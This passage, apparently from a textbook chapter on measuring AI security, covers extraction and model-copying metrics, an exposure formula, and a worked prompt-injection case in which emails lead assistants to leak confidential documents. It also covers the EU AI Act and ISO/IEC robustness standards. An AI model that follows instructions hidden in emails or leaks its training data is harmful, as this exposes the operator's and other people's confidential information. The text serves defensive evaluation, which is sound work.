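Suppose an attacker gets a model to produce 2,000 passages, 60 of which come from private training documents. An attacker who can't tell which 60 has gained little. If he runs a membership test and keeps 50 passages, of which 45 are real, he loses 15 real ones but can trust 90% of what he has. Carlini and colleagues make the general point that a missed record matters little to an extractor, whereas a false one makes the whole set less useful. A report on extraction should therefore give the number of records recovered, the share of candidates that were real, and the number of queries.

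The test should also define what counts as a match. If only exact copies count, a letter reproduced with one comma changed counts as safe, although the reader learns everything in it. If loose matches count, the total will include stock phrases that a model could produce without having seen the document. The tester can estimate how many by checking how often a model trained without the document produces the same text.

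Testers who control the training can plant canaries, made-up secrets whose only source is the training data. Suppose a developer adds 1,000 invented names, each with a random six-digit code, and later asks the model for each code ten times. Blind guessing would find about 0.01 codes in total, so even one correct code is strong evidence of memorisation. The developer also knows exactly how many secrets there were to find, unlike an outsider attacking a commercial model. But testers must add the canaries before training, so they can't use this method on a finished model.

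A low extraction score may only mean that the tester asked too few questions or asked them badly. Canaries can also understate the risk if each one appears only once in the training data, because a real telephone number may appear on hundreds of web pages, and a model is more likely to memorise repeated text.

### Copying a model

The usual measure of model extraction is agreement, the share of test inputs on which the copy $g$ gives the same output as the original $f$, for a stated number of queries:

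$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[g(x_i) = f(x_i)].$$

A copy's agreement with the original is different from its accuracy. If both models are right about 90% of images but make their mistakes on different ones, they agree on only 80%. Accuracy is the main concern for someone who wants to sell a cheap rival product, but someone who plans to develop adversarial examples on the copy and use them on the original needs the copy to make the same mistakes.

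A copy can agree closely with the original model even if the attacker learned little from querying it. If the attacker could have trained a model on public photographs that agreed with the original on 85% of inputs, a copy with 88% agreement gained only three percentage points from the queries. The tester should train such a model for comparison. Reporting agreement separately on inputs that the original gets wrong also helps, since two good classifiers will agree on most easy photographs anyway.

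A tester can make a defence against copying look strong by allowing too few queries or by choosing them at random. An attacker may learn much more from the same number of queries by choosing each one to resolve a disagreement between several draft copies. A useful test plots the copy's agreement with the original model against the number of queries, and continues until agreement levels off or the queries cost more than training a comparable model from scratch.

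Agreement between outputs is hard to use as a measure for a chatbot, because the original model may answer the same question differently each time. A tester can instead compare the probabilities that the original and the copy give to each next token. When an attacker recovers actual parameters, as researchers did with one layer of some commercial language models, the measure is how far the recovered values are from the true ones. Low agreement between outputs wouldn't show that the parameters were safe, because one stolen layer can't answer questions by itself.

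## Deciding what a score permits

An attack success rate or a robust accuracy describes how a model did in a test. Someone deciding whether to use the model needs to know the exposure of the whole system, meaning what a given attacker could achieve against it, at what cost and with what harm. A rough estimate of the number of harmful successes in a year is

$$H = n\,r\,p\,(1-s),$$

where $n$ is the number of attempts, $r$ is the share of them that reach the model, $p$ is the probability that an attempt succeeds once it gets there, and $s$ is the share of successes that the operator stops before they do harm. Multiplying $H$ by the average cost of a success gives the expected yearly loss. A test of the model estimates only $p$, and only for attackers like the tester's.

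The other quantities depend on the deployment. A model that approves loans will attract more attackers than one that sorts holiday photographs, and a login requirement keeps some attackers out. An operator can sometimes prevent harm after an attack, as when a bank holds a suspicious payment for a day, but it can't undo the leak of a contract. The estimate of harm should include harm to people other than the operator. If a chatbot helps someone make a weapon, nearly all the harm falls on strangers, so an operator who counts only its own losses will accept too much risk.

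The formula also treats the quantities as independent, although they affect each other. A high $p$ attracts more attempts once people hear about it, and one working attack can succeed against thousands of users on the same day. For very severe harms, the worst plausible year matters more than the average one.

### A worse score on a less exposed system

Suppose two companies each run an assistant that reads email. In the same prompt-injection test, attacks succeeded 1% of the time on company A's model and 20% of the time on company B's.

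A's assistant reads every message and can send email without asking anyone. B's assistant reads only messages from approved contacts, and it can save drafts but not send them. Attackers send each company 2,000 emails a year to try to steal a confidential document. Only 40 of these reach the model at B, because the attacker must first take over an approved contact's account. A's monitoring stops a quarter of the successful attacks. B's staff read each draft before sending it and notice seven out of eight that contain something they shouldn't.

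| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate in the test | 1% | 20% |
| Malicious emails a year | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Emails that reach the model | 2,000 | 40 |
| Emails whose instructions the model follows | 20 | 8 |
| Successes that the company stops | 5 | 7 |
| Documents leaked | 15 | 1 |

B's model did 20 times worse in the test, but B leaks far fewer documents. The drawback of B's restrictions is that the assistant can't deal with new customers and somebody has to read every draft.

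The choice of model still affects the number of leaks. With A's model inside B's system, the expected number would be 0.05 a year, or one every twenty years. With B's model inside A's system, it would be 300 a year. B's advantage also depends on the approved-contacts rule. If attackers found an easy way to take over those contacts' accounts and all 2,000 emails reached the model, B would leak 50 documents a year, more than three times as many as A. B should therefore test that rule as carefully as it tests the model.

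### What real attackers do

There is little evidence on whether test scores predict attacks on models in use. The best-known work on the subject, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), argues that attackers use simple tactics and that security teams have therefore given little priority to the defences researchers propose.

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then examined data from a security company's phishing detector, which could not confidently classify some 9,000 samples in July 2022 alone. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, attackers had used decades-old tricks. The company would have learned little about most of these samples from a test with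 small pixel changes.

Fooling the model is often not enough to get past the whole system. PromptRiskDB, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes a phishing case in which altered logos fooled the model that compares a page's appearance with known brands, but other parts of the detection system caught the attack. Facebook's spam detection, another of Apruzzese and colleagues' cases, has several layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers block attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries, and few events reach the deep learning at the bottom. The system also delays its response, so a spammer can't easily tell which change worked.

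A phishing contest from 2021 suggests that the number of queries is a poor measure of an attacker's effort. Contestants had to get past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of the field. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three of these papers gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

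These findings don't prove that attackers never use gradients. A database of reported incidents will miss attacks that nobody noticed, and Apruzzese and colleagues answer their own question with "We cannot prove it (yet)". Still, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim for network intrusion detection systems, adding that outsiders usually can't see such a system's gradients or query it. The paper uses this to argue against resource-intensive defences and for its own, which needs fewer resources.

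A gradient attack may still be a useful test even if no criminal computes a gradient. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best, much as GCG does but without the gradient. Such an attacker could find some of the same weaknesses, but more slowly. The argument that criminals don't compute gradients is even less reassuring for language models, because many of the strongest attacks are ordinary text written by a person or another model.

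In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis from Umeå University in Sweden, Meyers (2025) concludes that common robustness metrics are poor indicators of real-world adversarial performance. This conclusion comes from an empirical survey of attacks and defences in computer vision, so it is better evidence that the usual metrics omit important factors than that high-scoring products suffer as many breaches as low-scoring ones. Meyers also finds that attackers can often generate adversarial examples in linear time, which gives them a computational advantage over defenders. The thesis proposes a metric for predicting when a model will fail under attack, so that developers can reject weak designs early.

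More recently, in *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues (2025) collected phishing messages that employees of five companies had reported over ten months. All the messages had got past every security layer, but the recipients recognised them. The study therefore shows that up-to-date filters let attacks through and that people can stop some of them. It can't show how many messages fooled both the filters and the recipients, since nobody would have reported those.

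Testing directly whether scores predict breaches would require comparable scores for many deployed systems, along with records of attempted and successful attacks on each. Without such data, a tester can defend the claim that an attack works on a particular model much better than a claim about how many attacks will succeed next year. The inputs to $H$ are estimates, and a report should give a range for each.

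### Robustness and security in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as AI for hiring, education or law enforcement. Article 15, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and consistent performance throughout a system's life. It also requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring these levels.

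Article 15 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postponed it:

| Type of high-risk system | Article 15 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring or law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

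The regulation cites the late arrival of standards and national authorities as reasons. It also lets the Commission limit some requirements where product law already gives equal protection. A system on the market before the date that applies to it has to meet the requirements only if its design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A buyer in 2029 could therefore find a high-risk product that has never had to meet Article 15.

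The law treats errors and attacks separately. According to the European Commission's explanatory page, *Article 15*, systems should be resilient to errors, faults and inconsistencies, while adversarial examples, poisoning and breaches of confidentiality come under cybersecurity. The legal text, reprinted in *Article 15* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities.

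The law therefore classes adversarial action differently from most of the technical literature. The NATO survey lists it among the robustness challenges, and ISO/IEC's draft standard counts it as in-domain robustness, but under Article 15 it is mainly a security matter. A provider who has shown that a camera works in fog has evidence of robustness in the legal sense, but still needs separate evidence of how the camera performs against a burglar who waits for fog. This division is sensible because the first case requires average performance over likely weather, while the second requires worst-case performance.

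The security heading also covers more than the model. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks, and these measures must suit the circumstances and the risks. Company B's approved-contacts rule and its review of drafts would count, though neither would change the model's score.

The phrase "unauthorised third parties" fits a stranger who hides instructions in an email better than it fits a customer who is entitled to use the chatbot he is trying to jailbreak. The next part of the article, on inputs designed to make a model fail, does not specify who sends them, so a provider would be unwise to leave attacks by customers out of its tests.

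In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. conclude that the robustness and cybersecurity requirements both demand resilience against disruptions to performance, and they identify shortcomings in the provisions. The most practical shortcoming for a tester, noted by Tamponi and colleagues, is that Article 15 contains no parameters, metrics or acceptability thresholds. A provider can tell from the article that a model must resist adversarial examples, but not how large a change to test or what share of attacks may succeed.

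### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

Standards are supposed to fill that gap. Under the AI Act, if a provider follows a harmonised European standard, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. European standards bodies were to finish their work for the Act by 30 April 2025. Late that year, Tamponi and colleagues expected them to finish in early 2026, and in July 2026 the EU's legislators were still citing the delay.

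ISO/IEC 24029 is the international series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (ISO, 2021) gives an overview of existing methods. When Tamponi and colleagues wrote, it was the only international standard on robustness that the EU had adopted. Part 2 (ISO, 2023) covers formal methods, which produce proofs like the certificates for image classifiers. Part 3, on statistical methods, is the draft cited earlier for its life-cycle scheme and definitions. Voting on it closed on 28 April 2026, and it was still a draft in June.

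ISO/IEC's draft of Part 3 requires developers to justify their thresholds in writing but gives no values. Under the draft, the threshold should depend on the task, the intended use and good practice, and developers who have not set one at the start may choose it later based on a baseline measurement. A developer could therefore pick a threshold that the model already meets.

Its very short instructions on attacks list FGSM and PGD among the possible methods, but do not require an adaptive attack, several attacks or a budget large enough for the results to level off. A provider could therefore run only FGSM, which can miss nearly all the errors that a better search finds, and report a figure that is nearly worthless as evidence about attackers.

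One of the draft's tests passes a system if its performance does not drop too much under abnormal conditions. This can favour the worse model, because a more accurate classifier may lose more accuracy and still score higher under those conditions.

Tamponi and colleagues doubt that any general standard can be specific enough. They propose keeping general standards for shared principles and adding standards for particular fields, such as medicine. They also propose a repository of recommended tests, which the standards bodies would update as methods change. Providers could suggest new tests. The repository would keep up with new attacks better than a document that takes years to revise, but providers benefit from tests that their products pass, so it would also need contributions from people trying to break those products.

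### Absolute, relative and minimum pass marks

An absolute pass mark is a fixed level, such as an attack success rate of at most 1%. It means the same thing for every product, and an operator can derive it from the harm it is willing to accept. Suppose companies A and B will each tolerate one leaked document a year. At A, 2,000 emails reach the model each year and the company stops a quarter of successful attacks, so the attack success rate must not exceed $1/(2{,}000 \times 0.75)$, or about 0.07%. At B, 40 emails reach the model and the company stops seven-eighths of successful attacks, so the limit is $1/(40 \times 0.125)$, or 20%, which is 300 times A's limit.

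A regulator who imposed one of those marks on both companies would either let A leak hundreds of documents or force B to pay for protection it doesn't need. Absolute marks also depend on the strength of the attack. A model can pass in March and fail in September because testers have a better attacking program. This is awkward for the manufacturer, but it accurately reflects the change in risk.

A relative pass mark compares one model with another, as most of the MLCommons grades do. The comparison removes some of the error that a judge or a weak attack introduces into both results, and it helps a buyer who has to choose among the models on sale. But it can't show that any of them is good enough. If 30% of injections succeed against the reference model and 15% against a new one, the new one would still leak 225 documents a year at company A. ISO/IEC's draft recommends two of its methods only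 for comparing models. One is based on an estimate of the smallest harmful change, and the other on the curvature of the network's output.

Every acceptable system should meet a minimum pass mark, but meeting it does not show that a system is safe. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for jailbreaks works this way. A failure is hard to dispute because the tester can demonstrate the attack, and a list of known attacks is fairly cheap to run. However, buyers may read a pass as proof of security. Developers can also block each listed attack but leave close variants working, so somebody has to keep changing the list.

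For most decisions, it is best to start with a minimum mark, because it eliminates, with little effort, systems that fall to attacks anyone can look up. A relative comparison can then help choose among the rest. Only an absolute mark calculated for the particular deployment can justify putting a system into use, so regulators should require that calculation rather than set one number for everybody.

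### What a report has to state

A reader can use a score only if the report states:

- the exact version of the system, and which filters, permissions and monitoring were active during the test;
- the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and limits, with a reason for each limit and a note of easier attacks that the test left out;
- the number and origin of the inputs or attack goals, and how the score counts inputs that fail without an attack;
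- the attacks, their budgets, whether the testers adapted them to the defence, and whether the score was still changing when they stopped;
- what counted as a success, who or what judged it, and how often the judge was wrong;
- the result with its margin of error, alongside performance without an attack and a breakdown by goal or class;
- the pass mark, who chose it, and whether they did so before seeing the result;
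- the date of the test, and the events that would make a new one necessary, such as a model update or a stronger published attack.

Tamponi and colleagues summarise a published evaluation to which the list can be applied. The evaluation tested a classifier that detects kidney cancer in tissue images. The researchers trained it on slides from the Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection, and tested it on slides from the University of Aachen. They ran six attacks at three strengths each, and also tried two training methods meant to make the classifier more robust. The table compares the summary with what a hospital would need to know before using the classifier.

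| Item | In the summary | What a hospital would still need |
|---|---|---|
| System | A ResNet classifier | The version on sale, and who checks its diagnoses |
| Attacker | Someone who alters the images | Who could do this in the hospital, and why |
| Inputs | Slides from a second institution, with 450 image tiles for counting misclassifications | How many patients the tiles came from |
| Attacks | FGSM, PGD, FAB, Square Attack, AutoAttack and AdvDrop | The size of the changes, and whether more steps would have done more damage |
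| Success | Misclassification | Which errors would change a patient's treatment |
| Result | AUROC before and after the attacks, and attack success rate | The rate of missed cancers at the setting doctors would use |
| Pass mark | None | The highest rate of missed cancers that the hospital would accept |
| Date | None | Whether the results still hold for newer attacks |

The evaluation rightly used slides from a different institution, reported performance with and without attacks, and included AutoAttack. But the six attacks are less varied than they look, because AutoAttack already contains FAB, Square Attack and a version of PGD. With 450 tiles, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 4.6 percentage points either way, and more if many tiles come from the same patients, because tiles from the same patient tend to look alike. AUROC is the probability that the classifier gives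 a randomly chosen diseased sample a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. It averages over all thresholds, so it doesn't show how many cancers the classifier would miss at the threshold a hospital chooses.

Tamponi and colleagues consider tampering a plausible risk in digital pathology. But anyone who can alter stored slides may also be able to swap two patients' slides or edit the written diagnosis, and neither requires an attack on the classifier. A developer could use this evaluation to compare training methods, but a hospital worried about tampering should first find out who can change files in its image archive and whether anyone would notice.
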